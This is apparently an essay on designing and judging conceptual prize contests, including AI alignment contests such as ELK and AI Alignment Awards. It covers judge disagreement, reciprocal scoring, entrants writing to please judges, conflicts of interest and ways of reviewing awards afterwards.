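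Organisers can also adjust scores for harshness. The simplest method is to subtract each judge's average from that judge's scores. Suppose one judge averages 5 out of 10 and another averages 7. A 6 from the first judge becomes 1 and a 7 from the second becomes 0, so the adjustment reverses the order of those two entries. This is only fair if the judges read entries of similar quality, because a judge who happened to receive the worst ones will look harsh even if they aren't.

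Adjusting scores for each judge's harshness or leniency matters most in a screening round, where different people read different entries and a fixed pass mark applies to all. But even there, it won't remove much disagreement. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, it would raise the reliability of one score from 0.46 to 0.50. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing all harshness and leniency from the Norwegian scores would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

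The Norwegian data suggest that time may help more. Reviewers assigned to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than other panel members. Experts whom the funders chose for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15% more, which the researchers had not expected. Experts may notice more points on which informed people differ, or they may receive the most complicated applications, so an organiser shouldn't assume that specialists who disagree are bad judges.

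### Scoring before discussion

Discussion makes a panel look more reliable than it is. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels with a total of 42 experienced NIH reviewers, who assessed applications from the same pool of 25. Three reviewers read each application before the meeting and gave it a preliminary score. The panel then discussed the better applications and scored them again. Discussion moved the panels further apart, although the researchers had expected it to bring them closer together.

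*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement between reviewers using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among individual reviewers before the meeting, alpha was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Each panel had reached its own consensus, which did not predict the consensus of other panels.

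The rules of the meeting may explain part of the change. The three assigned reviewers announced their final scores aloud, and the other members were supposed to score within that range or tell the panel if they went outside it. Pier and colleagues also point to discussion of what the scores meant, such as the remark in their title. When panel members settle on a meaning for "outstanding", they become more consistent with one another, but another panel may settle on a different meaning.

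A Finnish study that Pier and colleagues cite came to a similar conclusion. It randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels that assessed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability.

One clear benefit of discussion is that a judge who has found a fatal error can tell the others. The NeurIPS committees that missed an incorrect proof would have made better decisions if someone had pointed it out. Organisers can keep this benefit by collecting independent scores first, then holding a discussion, then letting judges revise their scores in private. They should keep both sets of scores and ask for a short reason for any large change. A judge can reasonably lower a score after noticing a missed assumption in step three, but not just because everyone else disliked the entry.

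It also helps to discuss the entries with the widest spread of scores first, while the judges are fresh. If the most senior judge speaks last, the others are less likely to adopt that judge's opinion. These precautions take almost no effort, though the studies above didn't test them.

### Letting one enthusiastic judge decide

Averaging scores can eliminate an entry that one judge loves and the others dislike. A "golden ticket" lets each judge save one such entry. The Danish research funder Villum Fonden has given its reviewers a vote of this kind since 2017. The idea seems well suited to conceptual contests, where the one enthusiast may be the only judge who understood the entry.

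Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the reasoning behind the golden ticket on 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The study compared ways of choosing which of these papers to accept if the conference had had a few more places. One rule chose the papers with the highest average scores. Another looked for a lone supporter by measuring how far the highest score exceeded the second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. A lottery served as the benchmark. Wang then compared how often other researchers had cited the chosen papers two years later.

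When the extra places equalled 10% of the papers accepted each year, the average-score rule chose papers that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those chosen by the lone-supporter rule, which did about as well as the lottery. Wang also compared papers with the same average score and found no clear advantage for those that at least one reviewer had considered good enough to accept.

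This is a reason to give most extra prizes to the next entries on the list, but it doesn't rule out golden tickets. No reviewer in the data had used a ticket, and a judge who has only one may choose more carefully than a formula that picks out high scores. Wang could find citation records for only about 70% of the rejected papers. He also measured average success, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for a rare breakthrough. At one American energy agency he discusses, programme directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and this did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance.

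A contest can try golden tickets cheaply by letting each judge choose the winner of one small award alone. With four judges, awards of $500 would cost $2,000 in total, and the panel's average score would still decide the main prizes. Each judge should sign and explain their award so that readers know it represents one person's enthusiasm.

### Drawing lots between near-ties

When scores are this uncertain, the difference between the lowest-scoring winner and the highest-scoring loser is often luck. Suppose judges score entries out of ten, their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and *r* is 0.3. With four judges, the scores of two equally good entries will differ by about 0.7 points on average. If an organiser gives a prize to an entry with 7.4 and nothing to one with 7.1, another panel could easily reverse the result.

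Wang cites an analysis of 2,705 Australian grant applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. Only 9% of all applications would have won regardless of the reviewers.

Some funders respond by drawing lots. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among those that have used a lottery. Most of them set a minimum standard and draw at random from every application above it. The flaw is that a barely acceptable application can be chosen over a clearly better one.

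A contest can avoid this by giving prizes to the entries that are clearly ahead and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off. In the example, the draw could include every entry within 0.7 points of the cut-off. The rules should state the width of this band in advance, because an organiser who sets it after seeing the scores can choose whom to include.

Lotteries make more sense for prizes that are hard to divide, such as a job interview, a fellowship or the last place among the finalists. A funder usually can't split a research grant between two projects and expect both to succeed, but a contest can easily split $3,000 between two essays. AI Impacts and Cluelessness Critiques both handled close results by changing the prize amounts. A lottery also has the advantage of honesty, since the losers learn that the judges couldn't separate them from the winner.

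### Rewarding judges for predicting another panel

The remedies so far depend on judges making an honest effort, and organisers without ground truth can't reward them for being right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring to address this for questions that nobody can settle for decades or at all, such as which explanation of a risk is most insightful. An organiser randomly divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median judgement.

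In a contest, it could work as follows:

1. The organiser randomly assigns six judges to two panels of three, which don't communicate.
2. Each judge reads an entry and predicts the median score that the other panel will give it.
3. The organiser compares the prediction with the actual median and pays a larger bonus for a smaller error.

Suppose the other panel's scores are 5, 7 and 8, with a median of 7. A judge who predicted 6 earns more than one who predicted 3. If a judge expects the other panel to read carefully and look for the truth, the best way to predict its score is to do the same. A careless reader who misses a serious flaw will lose money when the other panel finds it. Judges also get this feedback within days.

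The incentive works only if the judges expect one another to be careful. If everyone on both panels gives every entry a 5, they all earn the full bonus without reading anything. The judges could also agree on a rule such as "longer essays get higher scores". Karger and colleagues recognise both dangers and say the ground rules must make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Keeping the panels' membership secret would help, but that is difficult because most plausible judges in the field know each other.

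A more basic weakness is that both panels may share an error. For example, nearly everyone in a field may believe an approach to the shutdown problem is hopeless when an entrant shows that it works. One judge follows the argument and thinks the entry deserves a 9. If she expects the other panel to give it a 3, she will earn more under reciprocal scoring by predicting 3 than by reporting her own judgement. The organiser then sees two independent panels agreeing that the entry is bad.

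Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers only "intersubjective truth", or agreement between people. They call it a silver standard and would trust it only where it reduces random variation or bias, or helps to predict checkable facts. They also want to use forecasters who have already proved accurate. An alignment contest can't select its judges that way, because nobody has a record of being right about which alignment ideas will work.

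Organisers can limit the damage by asking each judge for an honest score, which counts towards the prize, and a separate prediction of the other panel's median, which counts only towards the bonus. The judge in the example can then enter a 9 and predict a 3 without losing anything. A gap that large also shows that she thinks she has seen something the others will miss, so it would be worth asking her to explain it to both panels before the final decision.

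## Keeping entrants from writing for the judges

Entrants are tempted to write for the judges, shaping their entries to fit the judges' known beliefs rather than what they themselves think is true. A judge faces a similar temptation when she earns a bonus for predicting another panel, because she then has a reason to report that panel's opinion instead of her own. Writing for the judges mostly harms the organiser, who pays for new ideas but gets better-written versions of ideas the judges already had.

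### Why agreement pays

Economists have studied the same behaviour in companies. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm rewards them based on a subjective evaluation. The firm creates this incentive by trying to get them to work hard.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number and has a rough estimate. An employee can get a better one by working at it, but nobody will learn the true number, so the boss can't pay for accuracy. She can only pay more when the employee's estimate is close to hers, since two careful estimates of the same thing should be similar. This rewards the employee for seeking the truth, but also for finding out what she thinks, which is useless to her.

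Judges of a conceptual contest are in the boss's position because they have no ground truth. Suppose an entrant has to estimate the chance that a training method will work, and the judge gives higher marks the closer the answer is to her own. The entrant's analysis gives 60%. If he knows nothing about the judge, 60% is also his best guess of her estimate, so he does best by being honest. Then he hears that she puts the chance at about 30%. To minimise the expected squared gap between his answer and hers, he should now report a weighted average of the two numbers:

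weight on the hint = (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the entrant's error, *b* that of the judge's error, and *c* that of the error in what the entrant has heard about the judge. The table uses invented figures, with *a* = 100 and *b* = 300 (typical errors of 10 and 17 percentage points).

| What the entrant has to go on | *c* | Weight on the hint | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
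| Nothing | – | 0 | 60% |
| A rumour | 400 | 0.5 | 45% |
| A talk she gave last year | 100 | 0.8 | 36% |
| Her published estimate | 0 | 1 | 30% |

The entrant's evidence is the same in every row. His answer moves only because he knows more about the judge.

Most contests ask for arguments rather than numbers, so an entrant has to choose which argument to make. Suppose he could write an orthodox entry or an unorthodox one, and he believes the unorthodox one and can argue it better. His chances of winning depend on the judge:

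| Entry | If the judge holds the orthodox view | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodox | 20% | 5% |
| Unorthodox | 5% | 30% |

If he thinks the judge is equally likely to be orthodox or not, the unorthodox entry has a 17.5% chance of winning and the orthodox one 12.5%, so he writes what he believes. If he is 90% sure that she is orthodox, the chances become 7.5% and 18.5%. With a $10,000 prize, honesty would then cost him $1,100 in expected winnings. He switches to the orthodox entry once he is more than 62.5% sure that she is orthodox.

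Later work on yes men suggests that entrants in conceptual contests are especially likely to write for the judges. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins modelled employees competing for promotion and found that they become yes men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Alignment researchers often have strong opinions, and nobody will find out whether an entry was right before the contest ends. Nyman and Cummins also found that the problem is less severe when a firm pays each employee under a separate contract than when employees compete for one reward. By analogy, a contest that pays every entry above a published threshold should tempt entrants less than one that ranks entries.

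Economists disagree about whether incentive pay can avoid the problem. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and honesty. None of the alignment contests tried to design one. Organisers who want to follow Prendergast's advice could pay people a flat sum to study a problem, as one organiser of the AI Alignment Prize suggested for other reasons.

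Some people have an incentive to disagree instead. In Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* (2003), a person with better information than others realise may defy an instruction so that they will think he is capable. An entrant who attacks the judges' favourite theory may also be writing for the judges, if he expects them to admire his boldness.

### An experiment on flattery

Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, tested this kind of behaviour in a laboratory. Three workers did a task, and a manager chose which of them would be paid more. Everyone had also given opinions on four topics of artistic taste and public policy, all unrelated to the task. The manager could look at the workers' performance and opinions before choosing.

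In one version, the workers learned the manager's opinion and could change their own before the manager saw it, and most did. To find out whether they were flattering the manager or just liked to agree, the researchers ran another version in which chance decided the payments. Some workers still changed their opinions, but the comparison showed that most of the conformity was strategic. Workers who had performed badly conformed more, apparently to make up for it.

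Most managers rewarded the best performer, but a significant proportion rewarded agreement. Managers gave agreement less weight, but still some, when they knew workers could have changed their opinions. Robin and colleagues then found that charging workers a fee to change their opinions discouraged flattery. Tying managers' pay to the workers' output made managers give more weight to performance, but they still favoured people who agreed with them, and the workers flattered them as much as before.

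A contest judge has a harder job than these managers, who could see a worker's performance separately from his opinions. The opinions in an entry are part of what she has to judge. If she likes an argument for a conclusion she already shares, she can't easily tell how much of that is because of the argument and how much is because she agrees with the conclusion.

### Conclusions, assumptions and style

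Entrants can conform to the judges in their conclusions, their assumptions and their writing style. Conforming in conclusions is the most obvious. For example, someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% might argue for 10% because the panel is worried. Judges can partly guard against this because they know their own conclusions, so they can ask whether they would have accepted an argument of the same quality for the opposite conclusion.

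Shared assumptions are harder to notice. An ELK entrant might think worst-case reasoning is a waste of time but still write an entry that depends on it. The judges would see a competent proposal and have no reason to ask what the entrant would have written otherwise. Sometimes organisers want entrants to adopt their way of thinking. The Alignment Research Center recommended the worst-case problem as a way to "get into ARC's headspace", and AI Alignment Awards hoped its contests would help people to "think like an alignment researcher". That is sensible for a group looking for future colleagues, but a funder that wants to know whether its way of thinking is right would learn little from entrants who adopt it.

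Conforming in style usually does the least harm, although judges may mistake familiar vocabulary for understanding.

Organisers can reduce the confusion by listing which assumptions an entry must accept and which it may dispute. "Assume that the AI can deceive its trainers" and "assume that our research programme is worth pursuing" are very different requirements, and an entrant may not know whether either applies.

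### How judges treat unfamiliar ideas

Entrants have less reason to conform if judges don't mark down ideas unlike their own. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) turned a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. The competition sought research ideas on endocrine (hormonal) disease and received 150 short proposals. 142 of the school's researchers each scored 15 proposals, assigned at random. They rated likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

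To measure novelty, the researchers used the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical papers. A proposal was novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in an earlier paper. Judges gave the most novel proposals lower scores, an estimated 2.67 points below the least novel after adjusting for the subject, the author's record and other features. Most of this difference came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

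Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, so they acknowledge that the most novel proposals may actually have been worse. They think it more likely that judges misread ideas that don't fit what they already know.

In the same experiment, judges gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, by about one point between the closest and the most distant, so there was no sign that they favoured their own subjects. Because the assignment was random, this result is stronger evidence than the one on novelty. The researchers attribute it to experts seeing more of a proposal's flaws than outsiders do.

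Earlier research is mixed. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of committees at the US National Institutes of Health that found a bias in favour of researchers close to the committee members. But those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together, so the bias may have had more to do with people than with ideas. Several other studies tested whether judges favour work that cites them and found no such tendency. Entrants may therefore gain very little by citing the judges.

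The medical experiment shows that an entrant who picks a judge's specialty can expect a tougher reader. A panel of corrigibility specialists might therefore rate a good entry on corrigibility below an equally good one on a subject they know less well. If a contest covers several subjects, judges should compare entries within each subject before comparing the best ones across subjects. None of this shows how judges treat entries they agree or disagree with. The experiment measured whether a proposal and a judge's papers shared a subject, and researchers who work on the same subject can still disagree.

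### Guidance that also steers

The Alignment Research Center told ELK entrants which approaches it thought promising. It suspected that better training data alone would not solve the problem, and that a training method would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. The Center could imagine a clever method that looked only at behaviour, but it would hold such proposals "to a higher bar". The method of this kind that it found most plausible would make cheating the training process computationally difficult, perhaps by checking the model's answers for consistency.

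This advice could save an entrant weeks of work on an approach the Center had already explored. It also discouraged anyone with a good behaviour-only idea, because they now knew it had to be better than a rival's to win the same money. The advice may also help explain why so many winning proposals used consistency requirements, though entrants could have found that idea independently.

The Center's published counterexamples made its advice less harmful, because an entrant who ignored the advice could still try to show that a proposal survived all of them. Organisers who give similar advice should explain why they doubt an approach and what would change their minds, so that entrants who disagree know which objection to answer.

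AI Alignment Awards gave less guidance of this kind, but Koen Holtman drew his own conclusions from the judges' reputations. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the belief that alignment needs a scientific revolution. He thought this had become a minority opinion among people working on AI safety, so he worried about how less radical proposals would be judged.

The results are somewhat reassuring for Holtman, since Ethan Perez's team won a prize for tests of existing language models, which hardly need a scientific revolution. But we can't tell from the list of winners how many researchers shared his worry and decided not to enter, or how many wrote something more radical than they would have for other judges.

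Open Philanthropy (2023) kept its panel anonymous so that entrants would not target any one judge's beliefs. It did reveal that the judges came from both of its main teams, one working on global health and wellbeing and the other on the long-term future. It also told entrants that its published work on AI broadly represented the panel's views, so they still knew roughly what the judges thought.

Open Philanthropy had a reason to publish its judges' beliefs while keeping the judges anonymous. It rewarded entries for changing those beliefs, and entrants can't challenge beliefs they don't know about. The judges' probabilities also varied so widely that an entrant could not easily please them all with a single estimate. But anonymity did nothing to stop entrants from adopting assumptions found throughout the organisation's work. It also prevented outsiders from checking whether a judge knew a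 winner or had a stake in the question.

### A contest judged by the author it criticised

Cluelessness Critiques, a 2026 contest in moral philosophy rather than alignment, asked for replies to an argument by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. DiGiovanni was also one of the three judges, an unusually difficult position for an agenda owner.

His argument concerns people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In outline, it has three premises:

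- Such a person is justified in preferring one action to another only if its expected value is higher, in a broad sense of expected value.
- People should not put precise numbers on the value of their actions, or force themselves to make a best guess when they understand the consequences only vaguely.
- Whether people use formal models or informal reasoning, they understand the consequences of their actions across the whole cosmos too vaguely to compare them.

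DiGiovanni concludes that these people have no impartial reason to prefer one action over another. Entrants could attack a premise, argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, or accept it and explain what to do anyway. The organisers would publish and judge only essays that showed a clear grasp of the argument.

The other judges were Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen. Clifton had collaborated with DiGiovanni on related work and was grants director at Macroscopic Ventures, which funded the prizes. Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, had written about cluelessness but had no part in the series being criticized.

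Before the deadline, a reader asked whether it was strange for the author and his co-author to be on the jury, and whether this might muddle their incentives. The organiser who had struggled to recruit other experts agreed that this wasn't ideal. He pointed to Mogensen's independence but did not claim it fully removed the concern.

Another reader, a philosopher, asked whether an essay could win by arguing that people should give up impartial altruism. He compared such an essay to "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", W. V. O. Quine's attack on logical positivism, and doubted that a society of logical positivists would have given Quine's paper a prize. An organiser answered that the contest would value such arguments, provided they also fitted one of the three permitted types of reply.

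The organiser then passed on a comment from a judge. The judge thought that any plausible moral view needs some concern for consequences, since it is better to save two drowning children than one, and that a good essay should explain how that concern works without reintroducing cluelessness. Like the Alignment Research Center's advice, the comment was helpful, and entrants also learned from it what a judge wanted to read.

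### What won, and why no one received $50,000

First prize went to Elliott Thornley, who had also won the largest prize in AI Alignment Awards. He argued that even someone with very vague beliefs can rule out some actions. Suppose there are two plausible forecasts of the future. Action A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, action B is worth 0 and 10 respectively, and action C is worth 4 under both. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under either forecast, so it beats C. A person can therefore justifiably prefer the coin toss to C, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion.

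Clifton called this "a really neat argument" but was not convinced that it solved the problem. An action that is best under one plausible forecast can be terrible under another, so he thought this kind of support too weak to outweigh other moral considerations. His example was someone who works for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be best under one forecast, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best under another.

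Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticised the rule that a person may prefer A to B only if A is better under every plausible forecast. Under that rule, a single forecast favouring B rules out a preference for A, even if 99 others favour A. Vinding proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' ranges by the sum of half their widths. If A's expected value lies between 2 and 10 and B's between 0 and 4, the result is (6 − 2) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67 in favour of A. Mogensen praised the essay's rigour but was unsure how to understand a graded answer to a yes-or-no question. Clifton thought people could not apply the formula because the boundaries of their plausible forecasts are too fuzzy.

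The other second prize went to someone writing as Impartial Partially, who defended a method called bottom-up bracketing. A person using it looks at how an action affects each person separately and ignores everyone for whom the effect is unclear. If giving away a coat clearly helps one person, and nobody can tell whether it helps or harms anyone else, the coat should be given away under this method. DiGiovanni wrote that the essay made him more favourable to the method, though he doubted that people could use the best versions to decide what to do in practice.

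The judges withheld the prize of up to $50,000 because their minds had "not been significantly changed", as Aldred and Tremlett put it. An outsider can't tell from this whether the essays were too weak or the judges too attached to the argument. The argument's author had a professional interest in its being right, and Clifton's employer kept the money. Neither fact shows that the decision was wrong, and even an independent panel might have found that no essay met such a high standard.

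The published comments are better evidence of fairness. The judges gave first prize to an essay that directly attacked DiGiovanni's inference, and Clifton explained his doubts in enough detail for Thornley to answer. DiGiovanni published a comment on only one winning essay, the one on bracketing, which builds on his problem instead of trying to refute his argument. His colleagues commented on the two more critical essays. The organisers did not say whether they arranged this deliberately, but it would be a sensible rule.

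The comments also suggest that entrants did well when they shared the panel's assumptions. Clifton liked that Thornley had found new consequences within DiGiovanni's general approach to vague beliefs instead of arguing against it. An essay by Marc Moffett, one of several academic philosophers new to the forum that hosted the contest, reached the shortlist but won nothing. The judges found it particularly well argued but less significant or relevant to action. They may be right, but a panel's own interests influence its judgments of significance more than its other judgments.

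### Should agenda owners judge?

In a small field, there is a strong case for having agenda owners judge. DiGiovanni knew which objections he had already answered and could recognise when an entrant had misread him. AI Alignment Awards defended its judges similarly, saying that few other people had thought much about corrigibility or goal misgeneralization. The medical experiment also provides some support for using expert judges. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that ranking proposals by the scores of the experts closest to each topic would have moved each proposal by more than 30 places on average, and they thought this ranking was more meaningful, particularly among the best proposals.

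An agenda owner who accepts a decisive criticism may lose standing. Overcoming Bias describes a similar problem in companies. The yes-men model implies that bosses should hide their opinions until the last moment, yet real bosses usually announce them. One possible reason is that bosses have their own bosses, and a manager looks foolish to them if every subordinate disagrees. Judges known for a theory may face similar pressure from funders, colleagues and readers.

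Organisers can use an agenda owner's knowledge without giving that person a vote. The agenda owner could write a short reply to each finalist, pointing out misreadings and earlier answers to the essay's objections. The finalist could respond once, and the judges would then decide. In the Cluelessness contest, ten essays won or reached the shortlist, so at half an hour per reply DiGiovanni would have spent five hours. This process would lengthen the schedule and require another judge, and the organisers had already struggled to find one.

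### Hiding names

Vinding entered the Cluelessness contest under the pseudonym "unsharp". He had interacted with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. Aldred called this a great point and admitted that it had not occurred to him when he designed the contest.

The contest was well suited to blind grading because it excluded essays that had already appeared elsewhere. But the organisers published the entries online before announcing the winners, under whatever names the authors had chosen. They could have hidden the names without losing the public discussion by posting every essay under a number until the judges finished. This would have delayed entrants' recognition by a couple of weeks. Letting each entrant decide whether to be anonymous works less well, because well-known authors have a reason to use their names and unknown authors gain little from a pseudonym.

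Blind grading protects against favouritism towards friends and famous people, but it doesn't protect unorthodox ideas, because judges can still see what an essay argues. In the medical experiment, novel proposals received lower scores even though the judges didn't know who wrote them. Blind grading may also hide useful information from an organiser who wants to hire someone. In that case, judges can score the work first and look at the names afterwards.

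An organiser can also hide the judges' names, as Open Philanthropy did, and publish them with the results. Entrants then wouldn't know whom to write for, and readers could still look for conflicts of interest. But any objection to a judge would come after the awards, when it is awkward to act on. An independent person could check for conflicts between judges and finalists before the awards.

### Mixing the panel

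A mixed panel can protect unorthodox entrants even when everyone knows who the judges are. In the earlier example, suppose the panel has two orthodox judges and two unorthodox ones, and the organiser picks one of the four at random to award a prize. The entrant knows all four judges' opinions but faces a 50% chance of an orthodox judge, so he does better with the entry he believes in. With three orthodox judges and one unorthodox, he would submit the orthodox entry instead.

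If the four judges average their scores, an entry that mildly pleases everyone can beat one that two judges love and two dislike, so entrants might write something bland. An organiser who wants bold entries should let individual judges control at least some of the money.

Outside judges can disagree in ways that a small group of colleagues does not. But they need time to learn the problem, and they may give a prize to an objection that specialists answered years ago. One commenter on Open Philanthropy's rules thought the in-house panel was fine but suggested a later contest to try to build a wider consensus. This would require running two contests, one to inform the funder and one to test its views more widely.

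### Conflicts of interest

Contests have handled personal conflicts in different ways:

| Contest | Person | Connection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | Holden Karnofsky | Member of the Center's board | The Center said his proposals deserved $15,000 but paid him nothing |
| AI Alignment Awards | Ethan Perez | Adviser to the contest | The organisers paid only his three teammates |
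| AI Impacts essay competition | Bradford Saad | Judge who had worked with an entrant | Saad did not judge that entry |
| Cluelessness Critiques | Michael St Jules | Employee of the funder | The organisers named him a winner for his comments and split his $100 among the other four winners |

Saad's case is the only one in which a judge took no part in a decision. In the others, the organisers withheld money from someone connected to the contest, but the same people still assessed the work. For example, the Alignment Research Center evaluated proposals from a member of its own board. Withholding the money prevents the suspicion that a funder is paying its friends, and publishing the reason lets readers judge the assessment for themselves. Judges can still be generous to a colleague, however, which would matter more in a contest with a fixed number of prizes, because a colleague's win would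 deny someone else a prize.

Open Philanthropy avoided some of these cases by excluding its employees and their immediate families. A wider rule, such as excluding anyone who has worked with a judge, might exclude half the active researchers in a small field. Letting them enter and asking the judge not to judge their entries is more practical. But DiGiovanni would have had to leave the panel entirely to resolve his conflict, because every essay was about his argument.

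### Paying for the case against the judges

Organisers can also offer money to people who disagree with them. *Announcing a contest* invited criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, from within the movement. In 2022, the organisers set aside $100,000, with $20,000 for each winner, $5,000 for each runner-up and $1,000 for each honourable mention. They might also award another $100,000 for work likely to make the movement change course significantly.

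The organisers also encouraged people to nominate criticism by others, and said they might reward anyone whose nomination won. This is a good way to reach critics who would not enter a contest run by people they criticise. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it gave an award to the Forecasting Research Institute outside Open Philanthropy's own contest.

Prizes for criticism make disagreement profitable, which helps sincere critics but also encourages entrants to exaggerate their objections. The judges decide which criticism is best, so entrants may choose the kind that the judges enjoy. For example, a movement that prides itself on careful calculation may prefer an essay about a mistake in its calculations to one about whether it should calculate at all.

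An organiser could make the offer credible by naming one assumption the panel shares and reserving a prize for the best argument against it. Someone who already rejects the assumption should choose the winner, because that judge can better tell a new objection from a familiar one and has no stake in defending the panel. For an alignment contest, the assumption might be that a method has to work in the worst case. A $5,000 prize would show sceptics that they have a real chance, and at worst the organiser would spend the money on an argument that the rest of the panel finds unconvincing.

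## Publishing reasons and checking the awards later

An entrant who suspects that the judges favoured entries they agreed with cannot check this from a list of winners. Scores help only a little, because a 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether the judge found an error, misread a step or disliked the topic. Organisers can instead publish arguments, comments and caveats, some of which let readers check more than others.

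### What to publish in place of a score

The Alignment Research Center published the argument that defeated each main family of ELK proposals. In one family, the designer compresses the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it, to remove the details the reporter would need to guess what a person will believe. The Center's counterexample is a compressor that simulates the person. It works out which possible worlds the person would consider likely, then uses the shortest code that picks out one of them, so it copies the person's mistakes. The Center added that this might take too much computation, since the simplest version has to list every possible world. Readers therefore know to investigate whether the compressor has a shortcut.

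The Center did not post all the entries, though it encouraged entrants to post their own. Readers can assess its argument against a family of proposals, but they often can't check whether a particular proposal belongs in that family. When one of its researchers confused two submissions by the same person, the entrant had to point out the mistake.

AI Impacts published signed criticism of its winners as well as praise, and called this an essential part of the competition. For example, Thane Ruthenis defined philosophy as deriving new ontologies, meaning new ways to divide reality into parts that people can study separately. David Manley objected that theoretical physicists also do this when they ask whether strings should be a fundamental part of physics. Readers can judge for themselves whether that example refutes the definition.

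The winners could revise their essays before publication, which makes some of the criticism harder to follow. Chris Leong, who won $4,000, had entered a single essay arguing for training AI to imitate wise people. After the judges' feedback, he split it in two and put less emphasis on imitation. Rudolf Laine's original essay made a bolder claim about wisdom than the published version, and Manley's comments are about the original. If a criticism seems unfair, the author may have already fixed the passage it refers to. Organisers who allow revisions should publish the version the judges read alongside the new one.

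Open Philanthropy published a general caveat instead of comments on each essay. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries and often found some of an essay's arguments much more compelling than others. This discourages readers from treating a prize as an endorsement, but it gives them no specific judgments to check. David Wheaton's essay put the default chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, and readers can't tell whether the judges accepted that figure or only liked some of the reasoning. The judges could have made this clear with two sentences per essay, one on its best argument and one on the claim they doubted most.

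### The Future Fund's second panel

Published reasons help outsiders find mistakes, but someone still has to correct them. The Future Fund planned for this in 2022. Beckstead wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that this had been a mistake. The fund therefore asked Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters. The plan was as follows:

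1. The superforecasters independently read some of the entries that readers had upvoted or nominated.
2. They look for anyone who won nothing but would have won if the superforecasters had run the contest, for example because the entry changed their own probabilities enough.
3. If they think an entry deserved $500,000 or more, the fund pays at least $200,000, to no more than one entrant on each of its three questions.
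4. If they think an entry deserved one of the smaller prizes, the fund pays an additional prize.

The panel could add winners but not remove any, so it protected entrants if the fund overlooked a good argument, but it did not protect the fund from rewarding a bad one. The panel would also have missed good entries that few readers liked. Beckstead acknowledged that superforecasters had proved their skill only on shorter-term events, and described them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

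Impartial people can start from strong beliefs. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the risk from AI far below Beckstead's starting estimate. If the panel had started that low, an essay arguing that the risk is low could hardly have changed its probabilities. Yet people who thought the risk was low had the most reason to distrust the fund. If a second panel already agrees with an entrant, it should judge the quality of the argument rather than how much it changed the panel's probabilities.

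The fund collapsed before the contest's deadline, so it never carried out this plan. Good Judgment has had superforecasters review Joe Carlsmith's long report on AI risk and give their own probabilities, so such work is at least feasible. Entrants would have had no other recourse, because under its rules the fund did not allow appeals and could not explain individual refusals.

### Appeals, second panels and later reviews

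| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal by the entrant | A judge who misread the entry or confused it with another | Good entries whose authors don't complain |
| Second panel on a sample of entries | Decisions that depended on who was judging | Mistakes that both panels share |
| Review a year or more later | Flaws and uses that nobody saw at first | Entries that nobody read after they lost |

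An appeal takes little time to review if the entrant has to identify a specific factual mistake, such as an assumption the judge wrongly attributed to the entry. If 25 people appeal and each case takes half an hour, an organiser needs about 12 hours. But entrants can only appeal against reasons they have seen, and confident people will appeal more often than hesitant people with better cases.

A second panel can check the awards even if nobody complains. Suppose a contest has 24 finalists and six winners. The organiser gives all 24 to new judges, without saying which ones won, and asks them to choose six. If the new judges chose at random, they would pick one or two of the original winners on average. The probability of picking at least four would be under 2%, so four matches would be good evidence that the first panel's choices weren't arbitrary. Three matches would be less convincing, because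 chance produces three or more about 14% of the time. An organiser who can't afford to have all 24 entries read again could use only the finalists nearest the cut-off, where a reversal is most likely. The rules should state beforehand whether an entry that only the second panel chooses will receive money.

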